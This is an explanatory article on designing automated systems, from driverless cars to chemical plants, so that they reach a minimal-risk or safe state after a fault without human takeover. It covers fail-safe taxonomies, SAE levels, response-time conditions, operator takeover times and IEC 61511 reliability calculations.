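# Designing automated systems to reach a minimal-risk state without human takeover

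## Fallback states and why designers want them to work without a human

An automated system's fallback state is the condition it enters when it cannot or should not continue normal operation, such as after a breakdown or in circumstances its designers did not build it for. How hard it is to provide a good one depends largely on what the system controls. When the wire to a railway signal breaks, the signal shows "stop" and the next train halts in front of it, without anyone having to act quickly. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so after a fault it has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Most other systems fall somewhere between the two. A chemical plant can often close its valves and cool down. A driverless car can stop, but another car may then run into it.

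Fail-safe design began in nineteenth-century railway signalling. On a mechanical semaphore, the signaller pulls a wire to set the arm to "clear" while a counterweight pulls the other way; if the wire snaps, the weight returns the arm to "stop". In 1872 the American engineer William Robinson applied the same idea to electricity with the closed track circuit. A battery at one end of a stretch of line sends current along the rails to a relay, an electrically operated switch, at the other end. The relay holds the signal at "clear" only while it receives current. A train's wheels and axles short-circuit the rails, which cuts off current to the relay and changes the signal to "stop". A flat battery or a cut wire has the same effect, and a broken rail usually does too.

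This works because a stationary train is in little danger, since the signalling that stopped it also holds back the train behind. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, relay a remark by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. Adding processors to an aircraft therefore does not enable it to stop in mid-air.

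### Four responses to a fault

Engineers have used "fail-safe" and related terms rather loosely. Stolte and colleagues surveyed the automotive literature and found that some authors use "fail-operational" for a system that keeps its full function after a fault, while others use it for one that keeps just enough function to reach some defined condition. Their taxonomy separates the terms by four criteria: whether a fault is present, whether the system can stay in a safe state, whether it still performs its specified function, and how well.

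The researchers define a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when it exceeds the level people accept. That level is above zero, although the researchers concede that it might have to be zero from a legal point of view. A system can respond to a fault in four ways.

| Response | Does the function continue? | Safe state? | Everyday example |
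|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes, at normal performance | Yes | A mains smoke alarm switches to its backup battery in a power cut and detects smoke as well as before |
| Fail-degraded | Yes, below normal performance | Yes | A car engine in "limp home" mode lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | No; the system moves to a defined condition | Yes | A gas hob shuts its valve when the flame goes out |
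| Fail-unsafe | Perhaps | No | A smoke alarm with no backup dies silently in a power cut, while the household still relies on it |

Stolte and colleagues also state the definitions mathematically. For a particular combination of faults *f*, they set *o*(*f*) to 1 if the system is in a safe state and still performs its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not perform its function, and −1 otherwise. The system is fail-safe for *f* when *o*(*f*) = 0 and fail-unsafe when *o*(*f*) = −1. When *o*(*f*) = 1, the system is fail-operational if its available performance *p*<sub>a</sub>(*f*) reaches the nominal performance *p*<sub>nom</sub>, the level expected of a fault-free system, and fail-degraded otherwise.

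Which label applies depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, so one can infer little about a vehicle from a supplier's claim that a component is fail-safe. The taxonomy's first worked example is a car with purely electronic steering, in which two motors, A and B, move the steering rack. Suppose motor A develops a fault and exerts no torque. Motor A on its own is fail-safe. If motor B can supply the full range of torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B is weaker but can still steer the car safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Without motor B, the same fault in motor A would leave a moving car with no steering.

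### The terms of driving automation

Most of the vocabulary for driverless vehicles comes from J3016, a document in which SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving, which includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and choosing manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that can perform that whole task on a sustained basis. Its *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its engineers designed it to work, such as certain roads, weather, speeds and times of day.

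*Fallback*, in SAE's sense, is the response to either a system failure that affects performance or an exit from the operational design domain (J3016, cited in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). If the trip cannot or should not continue, the fallback ends in a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The *minimal-risk manoeuvre* is the driving that brings the vehicle to that condition.

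The minimal risk condition depends on the vehicle and the fault. An EU-funded glossary, CCAM Taxonomy's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances ahead, might stop where it is.

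SAE's levels differ in who performs the fallback. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted and is responsible for reaching the minimal risk condition. At Level 4 the system must reach that condition without human help. Level 5 has the same requirement, but the system isn't limited to an operational design domain.

### A stopped vehicle may not be in a safe state

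SAE's definition requires a minimal risk condition to reduce the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to an acceptable level. Stolte and colleagues therefore note that the condition "may exceed the accepted risk threshold", in which case it is not a safe state. For example, suppose that driving on with a blinded sensor carries a hundred times the accepted risk, and stopping in the traffic lane carries five times the accepted risk. Stopping is clearly the right choice, but the stopped car is still not in a safe state because its risk remains above the threshold.

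ISO documents disagree on whether a minimal risk condition is the same as a safe state. ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without any malfunction, treats them as the same, whereas ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, distinguishes them. Stolte and colleagues also distinguish them, but when they apply their taxonomy to a driverless car, they have to assume a proof that its minimal risk condition is a safe state. They leave that proof to further research.

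An earlier study, which shares several authors with the Brettin article, simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how fast the following driver reacted, and judged the strategy unsafe. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it is little guide to how often such a stop would end in a crash, but it is enough to show that a stopped car can't be assumed to be safe.

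A second difficulty is deciding what "minimal" is relative to. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that the definition is circular if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach with its current abilities. Any system that reliably stops, anywhere, would then reach it, so every such system would count as Level 4 and Level 3 would disappear. The essay therefore proposes two terms. The *attainable* condition is the best that the system can manage now. The *expected* condition is what a working system should manage, given the road and the rest of the vehicle, and it normally means stopping outside the traffic lane.

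If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the best the driving system can do is also the best the car can do, because no driver of any kind could reach the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, the two differ. Stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do without sensors, but the car itself could have reached the shoulder, so the driving system has failed. A drawback of the proposal, which its author admits, is that someone has to decide whether parts such as brake actuators belong to the driving system or the vehicle. It is still a useful check when judging a fallback, since without it a poorly equipped system can pass just by doing the little it is able to do.

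The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, records one step in the change, a May proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" fits SAE's definition better because it implies only that the risk has come down. Manufacturers must separately show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, as UN News (2026) reported. But SAE noted in April, in another GlobalAutoRegs entry, that the text did not require anyone to report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe place. The rules are not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within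 six months.

### Why not hand control to a person?

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic case against relying on a human backup. It deals mainly with industrial process control. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then spends most of the time monitoring. People monitor badly when little happens, and their manual skills fade without use. An operator who has not been controlling the process also needs time to work out its current state, and a driver at motorway speed may not have that time. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work. Better automation makes this worse, because operators take over less often and so get less practice.

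Bainbridge's argument shows that human backup is weaker than it looks on a design drawing. Whether an automatic fallback is stronger in a particular case still depends on whether engineers can work out a good response in advance.

Using a remote operator does not solve the problem either, and it adds dependence on a radio link. Brettin and colleagues describe a driverless car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, a person elsewhere who advises the vehicle or, in some systems, drives it. Halfway through the site, the connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and the automated system was not designed to drive there. The car might hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits it. The researchers propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal-risk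 manoeuvre by itself.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

The main doubt about automatic fallbacks is that they cover only the failures their designers thought of. This follows from how Stolte and colleagues define labels such as "fail-safe". They attach each label to a specific combination of faults, and they point out that a single uncovered combination invalidates a label given to a whole system. Calling a system fail-safe without qualification would require knowing every combination, which they call "challenging to say the least". A system with *n* distinct possible faults has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, counting the one with no fault, so twenty faults give more than a million.

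Car engineers often cut the list from a million entries to twenty by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time. This assumption is reasonable when faults are independent and rare, but it is wrong for a common-cause failure, in which one cause, such as a flood or a shared software error, disables several redundant parts together.

The taxonomy is based on the assumption that engineers specified the system adequately and fully accounted for its technical limits, so even a complete list of faults would leave out some failures. A camera that works perfectly but has never encountered a certain kind of road layout has no fault in this sense, and none of the four labels describes what the car does next. The doubt is greater here than with broken parts, because engineers can at least list the parts.

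Railway engineers learned early that a fail-safe mechanism protects against only some failures. At Abbots Ripton in England, in January 1876, snow and ice held signal arms at "clear" after signalmen had set them to "stop", and an express ran into a coal train. A counterweight designed to move an arm to "stop" when its wire snaps may not move an arm that is frozen in place. In nuclear engineering, Stolte and colleagues report, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation.

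A human backup has an advantage in principle, because a person can improvise a response that no designer prepared. But Bainbridge pointed out that instructors cannot simulate unknown faults, so operators face them without training.

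## Deciding whether a safe state exists and whether it can be reached in time

A designer usually starts by listing the states the system could fall back to. The right one can change from hour to hour, even within a single plant. Lundteigen (2026), in the engineering course text *Safety Instrumented Systems*, notes that some chemical plants should keep running until a particular reaction has finished, because stopping halfway could cause a runaway, in which the reaction produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it. If no one state is safe in all situations, Lundteigen advises choosing the state that is safe for the most critical operating mode.

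### Five questions about each candidate state

For example, a lift that loses mains power has two obvious options. It can stop where it is, or creep to the next floor on battery power and open its doors. The designer can ask the same five questions about both.

1. *Can the system reach the state with what still works?* The lift can always stop, because springs clamp its brake shut when the current holding the brake open disappears. It can reach the next floor only if the battery, the motor and the door mechanism all work. The designer has to repeat this check for every failure, since the failure that makes a fallback necessary may also prevent the system from reaching it. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on what happens after a driverless vehicle stops, gives the example of a failure that makes the vehicle swerve into the left lane and stop in a riskier position.

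2. *Does the state stay stable without active control?* A spring-loaded brake holds the lift for as long as necessary. A nuclear power plant needs its cooling water to keep flowing, so its designer also has to ask how long the pumps and their power supply will last. The same applies to a car that keeps driving on a backup computer. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) treats both the time and the functions available in such backup operation as limited.

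3. *Is the risk lower than that of continuing?* The answer often depends on the surroundings. Passengers stuck between floors are in little danger unless one of them is ill or the building is on fire. On the road, a stop is riskier on a highway than on a slower street because the traffic behind is moving so much faster than the stopped vehicle. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre that ignores the vehicle's surroundings does not deserve the name "minimal-risk manoeuvre", even if it happens to end well.

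4. *Does the state shift danger to others?* A plant that closes a valve to protect one vessel may raise the pressure in the pipe upstream. When a driverless car pulls over, other road users may have to adapt to it, and Stolte and colleagues conclude that engineers can judge whether a safe state is suitable only by looking at neighbouring systems too.

5. *Can the system leave the state again?* Passengers can walk out of a lift at a floor, but someone has to rescue them from a lift between floors. Leaving may also be dangerous when nothing is broken. A remote operator may decide that a working vehicle should stay on the hard shoulder, according to *Automated vehicles*, because rejoining the traffic is riskier than waiting.

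A "no" to the first question rules a state out, but the answers to the others are matters of degree. For example, firing an airbag can't be reversed, but it is still the right response to a crash.

### The time condition

A fallback state is useful only if the system gets there before the accident. The designer therefore needs

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> < *T*

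where *T* is the time the fault needs to become an accident. The action ends when the system is actually in the fallback state, which may be well after the computer sends its command. The figures should also be worst cases. The OPC Foundation's *safety function response time*, a definition from a specification for industrial communications, covers the longest time from the sensor's signal until the valve or motor reaches its safe state, even with errors or failures in the safety function itself.

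In process plants, *T* is the *process safety time*. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the equipment users' association EEMUA, defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on automatic shutdown functions, instead counts from the trip point, the reading at which the shutdown starts, because engineers may be unable to say when the original failure began. A table in the trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) splits the process safety time into the time to reach the trip point and the time left after it.

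The choice of when the process safety time starts can matter a lot. If a blocked outlet would burst a vessel in ten minutes, and the pressure takes six minutes to reach the trip point, the shutdown has four minutes. An engineer who reads "process safety time: ten minutes" in a specification and assumes the clock starts at the trip point could choose a valve that is far too slow.

For road vehicles, the ISO 26262 standard uses the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The worst driving situation sets this figure, so a steering fault has to be survivable on a bend as well as on a straight, empty road. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement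 to decide when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers introduce a fault, measure how long the score takes to cross a threshold, and use the shortest time they find for each hazard. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but others can see and question that choice.

*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts the automotive terms to networked devices. It divides the response into a detection interval and a reaction interval, which together must fit inside the fault-tolerant time interval. If the reaction is to switch to a backup computer, the switching logic must also select the correct computer within that interval.

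A moving vehicle's deadline changes from moment to moment, so its software may need to keep recalculating it. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes an architecture for automated driving that does this by calculating a "last safe intervention time". The software takes the vehicle's intended path, replaces everything after time *θ* with an escape manoeuvre, and predicts the risk. The last safe intervention time is the largest *θ* for which the predicted risk stays below a threshold throughout. If the car could follow its plan for another 1.5 seconds and still escape, but not for 1.6 seconds, it has 1.5 seconds left to begin the manoeuvre. The calculation depends on an accurate risk prediction, and a car with a damaged sensor may predict badly.

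Meeting the time condition on the day of installation is not enough, because equipment slows down. Valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. A common rule of thumb allows for this by requiring a new shutdown function to respond in less than half the process safety time. Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary, since it ignores both the type of equipment and how long it stays in service before an overhaul, and suggests estimating the slowdown directly. If the response time grows by *G* per cent a year for *M* years, one model is

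*t*<sub>old</sub> = *t*<sub>new</sub> × e<sup>*GM*/100</sup>

The half-time rule corresponds to the response time growing by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in ten years. Dearden suggests 7 per cent as a starting figure where deposits or corrosion are likely, 2 per cent for valves and sensors in clean service, and 0.5 per cent where engineers expect no significant slowdown. At 2 per cent, a valve that takes 20 seconds when new takes about 24 seconds after ten years. Dearden admits that these figures are suggestions "for want of anything better" and tells users to replace them with their own test results.

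### Comparing the fallback with carrying on

A state can pass the time condition and still be the wrong choice if continuing is safer. The risk of a fallback has three parts:

*R*<sub>fallback</sub> = *R*<sub>reach</sub> + *r*<sub>hold</sub> × *h* + *R*<sub>leave</sub>

*R*<sub>reach</sub> is the risk while the system moves to the minimal-risk state, including the risk that it never gets there. *r*<sub>hold</sub> is the risk per hour in that state, *h* is the number of hours spent there, and *R*<sub>leave</sub> is the risk of leaving. The designer compares the total, *R*<sub>reach</sub> + *r*<sub>hold</sub>*h* + *R*<sub>leave</sub>, with the risk of continuing in degraded form, which is roughly the hourly risk multiplied by the hours remaining. Each term should include harm to outsiders, or a fallback could look good just because it moves the danger onto them.

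Suppose a ship's engine starts to overheat six hours from port. The captain could anchor and wait for a tug, or continue at low power. In this example, the chance of a serious accident is 20 in a million while anchoring, 5 in a million for each hour at anchor, and 30 in a million during the tow to port. If the ship continues, the chance is 15 in a million per hour, or 90 in a million for the whole trip.

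If the tug arrives after four hours, anchoring is the better choice, with a total risk of 20 + (5 × 4) + 30 = 70 in a million. If the tug takes twelve hours, the total is 110 and the ship should continue. The two options are equal at eight hours. The choice here depends on how long help takes to arrive, which a designer concentrating on the engine could easily overlook.

Designers rarely know these numbers accurately. If the risk of continuing were 10 in a million per hour instead of 15, the ship should keep going even with a tug four hours away. The calculation also treats the hourly risk as constant, but an overheating engine may get worse, so it makes sense to vary each estimate and see whether the decision changes.

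Some designs make a simpler comparison. In *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), a software module classifies how severe a fault is. If the vehicle can safely continue, perhaps with reduced functions, it does so. Otherwise it starts a fallback manoeuvre to reach a safe state. This rule is reasonable when a safe state is reliably available. But when stopping is also dangerous, it may be less dangerous to continue for another minute, even if the vehicle cannot do so safely.

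### How long people need to take over

Handing control to a person has to meet the same time condition. The person must notice the warning, work out what is wrong and act before *T* runs out.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, each for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its members had little reason to hurry. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time available. In direct comparisons, using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover. In everyday use, however, a driver may go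 months between takeovers.

The danger comes from the slowest drivers, and the mean of 2.72 seconds does not show how long they take. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the reported averages excluded drivers who never responded, such as any who had fallen asleep.

A later analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, linked shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. This may be partly because emergencies demand both a quick takeover and hard braking. Zhang and colleagues found faster takeovers in urgent situations, but the later analysis associated urgent requests with takeover times 36.7 per cent longer. Given these conflicting findings, designers should not rely on a more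 urgent warning to make up for a late one.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives drivers more time than the average. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car starts its minimal-risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. The warning must become more insistent within the first four seconds. The system keeps driving during the request, so the driver gets the full ten seconds only if the system can still drive. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

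When the system knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that the car can stop before the event if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres during a ten-second warning, then needs roughly another 160 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the limit the regulation sets for most of the braking. Unless the car slows down during the warning, the request must therefore come more than half a kilometre before the exit.

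### Operators answering alarms

Plant operators usually have minutes instead of seconds, but they also have more to diagnose. Process engineers treat an operator's response to an alarm as a *protection layer*, a safeguard that can stop an accident by itself, and credit it with reducing the risk by some factor. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, limits the credit for an alarm and an operator to a factor of 10, which means assuming that they fail at least one time in ten when needed. A company claiming more must treat the arrangement as a safety instrumented system, which has much stricter requirements.

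The conference abstract *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies assumed alarms did not reduce risk at all, while others assumed they reduced it by a factor of up to 100. The higher figure is hard to defend. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculates examples in which the hardware alone fails with a probability of 0.045 when it is part of the ordinary control system and 0.024 when it is safety-rated. Even with a perfect operator, these alarms would reduce risk by a factor of only about 22 or 42. With the ordinary hardware and an operator who misses one alarm in ten, the alarm and operator together fail about 14 per cent of the time, which reduces risk by a factor of roughly 7.

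*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026), a paper from a process-safety consultancy, gives credit for an operator's response only if there is a clear alarm, a practical action and enough time to perform it, and the operator is not in harm's way at the end. The paper recommends measuring how often operators fail, but reports that the need to validate human responses has stopped many companies from using those responses as protection layers. HSL (2016), the regulator's laboratory, notes that it is difficult to establish whether operators stay as reliable as originally estimated.

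### A reactor that loses cooling

Suppose a chemical reactor loses its cooling and will run away ten minutes after its temperature passes the alarm point unless it is isolated by closing its feed valves. An automatic system can detect the problem and isolate the reactor in 20 seconds. An operator needs 15 minutes to diagnose the fault and do the same.

The automatic system uses about 3 per cent of the available time. Even if its valves slowed to a quarter of their original speed, it would finish with more than eight minutes to spare. The operator is five minutes too late and would fail every time, however skilled. The alarm should therefore get no credit as a protection layer, and assigning it a factor of 10 would be an error.

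Now suppose the reaction is much slower and takes three hours to run away, so the operator has plenty of time. Say the reactor loses cooling once every ten years, but a poor temperature sensor gives five false readings a year. Each isolation carries a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful leak, mostly during the restart. The automatic system isolates the reactor an average of 5.1 times a year, which causes a leak about once every 20 years.

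An operator can check the reading against other instruments. If the operator recognises every false reading but fails to deal with one real loss of cooling in ten, there will be about one runaway a century and very few leaks. That makes the operator a better choice than the automatic system, unless a runaway does more than about five times as much harm as a leak.

With three hours available, the designer can use both the operator and an automatic system. An alarm can alert the operator at one temperature, and the automatic system can isolate the reactor at a higher one if the operator has not solved the problem. Lundteigen describes this common arrangement, in which a "high" reading sounds an alarm and a "high high" reading starts the shutdown. The automatic system should have its own sensor, or the same false reading could set off both.

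### Setting the trigger

The reactor's false readings show why the trigger needs as much attention as the fallback state. A more sensitive trigger misses fewer real faults but causes more needless stops. The right sensitivity depends on how dangerous the fallback is. Let *F* be the risk of entering the fallback state and *A* the risk of continuing with a real fault. If normal operation carries negligible risk, the system should stop whenever the probability that the fault is real exceeds *F*/*A*.

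If continuing with a real fault is 100 times as risky as stopping, the system should stop once the probability of a fault exceeds 1 per cent. If continuing is only twice as risky, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Railway signals can therefore turn to "stop" at the slightest sign of a fault. An airbag needs much stronger evidence because, as Lundteigen notes, one that fires during normal driving can make the driver lose control. Making the fallback safer allows a designer to make the trigger more sensitive, and so catch more real faults.

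Better evidence usually takes time to collect. Plants often require several sensors to agree before they shut down, or wait a few seconds to see whether an odd reading persists. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time*, a post on a practitioners' forum, counts signal filters and delay timers as part of the total response time. A five-second delay matters little when a reactor has ten minutes to spare, but it could use up the entire fault-tolerant time interval of a car's steering system.

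Fail-safe equipment causes needless stops. A shutdown valve that springs closed when it loses power will close in any power cut, even when the process is not in danger. Lundteigen describes these extra stops as a consequence of putting safety ahead of production.

No setting helps with a fault that produces no signal. Lundteigen warns that many dangerous faults in shutdown systems are undetectable in normal operation. A shutdown valve that has seized open looks healthy because it is normally open, so staff may discover the fault only when they test the valve. If they test it once a year, and it is equally likely to seize at any time, a seized valve will have been useless for six months on average before they find out. Designers can make some hidden faults visible by adding self-checks. For example, a pressure transmitter that detects an internal fault can send a reading outside its valid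 range, so that the control system can identify the reading as invalid.

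## Automatic shutdown in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries usually reach their fallback state automatically through a *safety instrumented system*, a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that shuts down the process and is separate from the plant's normal controls. Engineers can estimate quite precisely how often such a system will fail when needed. In doing so, however, they assume that they chose the right fallback state and that the equipment can hold the plant in it. Both assumptions were wrong in two American refinery explosions.

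### One shutdown function, from sensor to valve

*Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a set of training slides by a Honeywell engineer, gives the example of a vessel that can withstand 5 bar. The normal controls keep it at 3 bar by adjusting a control valve. If that valve sticks open, the pressure rises. An alarm sounds at 3.5 bar, the automatic shutdown acts at 3.75 bar, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 4 bar if the shutdown has not worked.

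A typical shutdown of this kind has four steps.

1. A pressure transmitter measures the pressure and sends the reading to the *logic solver*, a computer built for safety functions.
2. The logic solver compares the reading with the 3.75 bar limit. If the reading is higher, the logic solver switches off its output current.
3. That current was powering a solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve on an air line. Without current, the solenoid valve lets the air out of the line.
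4. The air pressure was holding a large shutdown valve open against a spring. The spring now closes the valve, which stops the flow into the vessel.

This chain is a single *safety instrumented function*. A safety instrumented system usually performs many functions, which have different sensors and valves but share a logic solver. Lundteigen considers the sharing generally acceptable because the events that trigger different functions are unlikely to happen at the same time.

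The plant needs current and air pressure to keep running, but not to shut down. A blown fuse, a cut cable or a burst air hose therefore closes the valve, just as high pressure does. Engineers call this design *de-energise to trip*, and it follows the same principle as Robinson's railway track circuit. A valve that needed power to close might stay open in an accident, because a fire could already have burned through its cable.

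Some safety functions, such as starting a fire pump, need power. Where a device cannot be fail-safe, Lundteigen recommends giving it additional energy supplies, such as a local battery or a store of pressurised fluid.

De-energise-to-trip design does not protect against hidden faults, such as a shutdown valve that has seized open. Engineers call these *dangerous undetected* failures, and most of the reliability calculation concerns them.

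### Why the shutdown is separate from the normal controls

Plants often have to shut down because of a fault in the normal controls. Suppose the controls and the shutdown function shared a pressure transmitter that stuck at 3 bar while the real pressure rose. The controller would leave the valve open, and the shutdown would never start.

Goteti assumes that the vessel's controls fail once in ten years, and that the shutdown function and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. If these failures are independent, and the escaping contents always ignite, the expected number of explosions per year is

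0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

This is one explosion every 100,000 years, which just meets the target in the example. But if a shared transmitter caused a quarter of the control failures, the shutdown function would be useless in those cases. Those failures alone would cause 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00025 explosions a year, which is 25 times the target.

Shutdown systems aren't always completely separate. Lundteigen describes offshore platforms on which the process shutdown system and the more drastic emergency shutdown system close the same large valve. Each system has its own solenoid valve, so the emergency system can still close the large valve if the other solenoid valve fails, but neither system can close the large valve if it jams.

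### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry. It sets out goals and procedures and leaves most equipment choices to the company. The company first analyses how often each dangerous event would occur without the shutdown function, then works out how much the function has to reduce that risk and records the result in a *safety requirements specification*.

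This document must define the safe state of the process for each function. Lundteigen distinguishes the safe state of the plant from the safe state of a device, which is the position that helps bring the plant to its safe state. A valve on a fuel line usually has to spring closed when it loses power, but an otherwise identical valve on a cooling-water line may have to spring open.

The standard also requires engineers to look for states that are safe on their own but dangerous together. For example, one vessel can safely release its gas to the flare, the stack where a plant burns off unwanted gas, but ten vessels doing so at once might overload it.

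The specification also covers the response time, the interval between tests, and how staff reset the function or bypass it for maintenance. It should define what happens when the system detects a fault in itself. In Goteti's example, a detected transmitter fault starts a repair timer, and the valve closes if the timer runs out.

A safety instrumented system may stay in service for 15 to 30 years, so its owner has to keep checking whether it still meets the requirements. If staff find more failures than the designers expected, the owner can test more often, replace the unreliable parts or redesign the function.

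### The probability of failure on demand

The usual measure of a shutdown function's reliability is its *average probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the probability that the function will not work when needed. IEC 61511 and its parent standard, IEC 61508, divide the range of PFD values into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs).

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Meaning |
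|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Fails at most 1 time in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Fails at most 1 time in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Fails at most 1 time in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Fails at most 1 time in 10,000 |

These figures apply to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year on average. For functions it needs more often, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2, and occasionally SIL 3.

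For a single device, or *channel*, the PFD depends on two quantities. The first is *λ*, the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour. The second is *τ*, the number of hours between tests. Immediately after a successful test, the probability that the device has failed is zero. It then rises in an almost straight line, reaching about *λτ* just before the next test. The average is half of that:

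PFD<sub>one channel</sub> ≈ *λτ*/2

Adding a second device makes the function more reliable if either device can start the shutdown by itself. With this arrangement, called *one-out-of-two* voting, the function fails only if both devices have failed. In *two-out-of-three* voting, the plant shuts down when any two of three devices signal a shutdown, so the function fails if any two have failed.

If the devices fail independently, the probability that both devices in a pair have failed by time *t* is about (*λt*)<sup>2</sup>, which averages (*λτ*)<sup>2</sup>/3 over the test interval. This is the PFD for one-out-of-two voting. Three devices form three pairs, so the PFD for two-out-of-three voting is three times as high.

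In practice, some failures are not independent. Cold weather may freeze the pressure lines to every transmitter, or a technician may make the same calibration error on each one. The simplest way to include common-cause failures is to assume that a fraction *β* of each device's failures affects all the devices together:

PFD<sub>one-out-of-two</sub> ≈ [(1 − *β*)*λτ*]<sup>2</sup>/3 + *βλτ*/2

PFD<sub>two-out-of-three</sub> ≈ [(1 − *β*)*λτ*]<sup>2</sup> + *βλτ*/2

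The last term is the same in both formulas because the redundant devices behave like a single device when one cause disables them all. The single-channel formula, *λτ*/2, already includes every failure, so it needs no separate common-cause term.

In *Reliability Analysis*, another text for the same course, Lundteigen works through an example with one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, yearly tests and a common-cause share of 5 per cent. A year has 8,760 hours, so *λτ*, the failure rate times the test interval, is 0.00876.

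| Arrangement | Independent failures | Common-cause failures | Total PFD | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | None | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00002 | 0.00022 | 0.00024 | SIL 3 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.00007 | 0.00022 | 0.00029 | SIL 3 |

Common-cause failures contribute about 90 per cent of the total probability of failure for one-out-of-two and 76 per cent for two-out-of-three. Because of them, adding a second device makes the function 18 times as reliable, rather than about 170 times. Further devices make little difference. If any one device can start the shutdown, Lundteigen's figure for the probability of failure is about 0.00022 with either three or four devices.

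Reducing the common-cause share is therefore usually better than adding a third or fourth device. Cutting *β* from 5 to 2 per cent would lower the PFD for one-out-of-two voting from 0.00024 to 0.00011. Engineers can reduce *β* by running cables along separate routes or using sensors that work on different physical principles. Lundteigen reproduces a checklist that awards points for such measures and converts the score into a *β* between 1 and 10 per cent. The conversion relies heavily on expert judgement because common-cause failures are too rare to provide much data.

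The formulas also assume that a common cause disables every device, but it might disable only two out of three, which is still enough to defeat two-out-of-three voting. A Norwegian method called PDS allows for this by doubling the common-cause term, which would raise the PFD in the example to about 0.0005, still in the SIL 3 range.

### The rest of the function

A complete function consists of sensors, a logic solver and valves, and its PFD is roughly the sum of their separate PFDs. Lundteigen combines the three sensors from the example with one logic solver and two shutdown valves in series, either of which can stop the flow. The valves fail three times as often as the sensors, and their common-cause share is 10 per cent.

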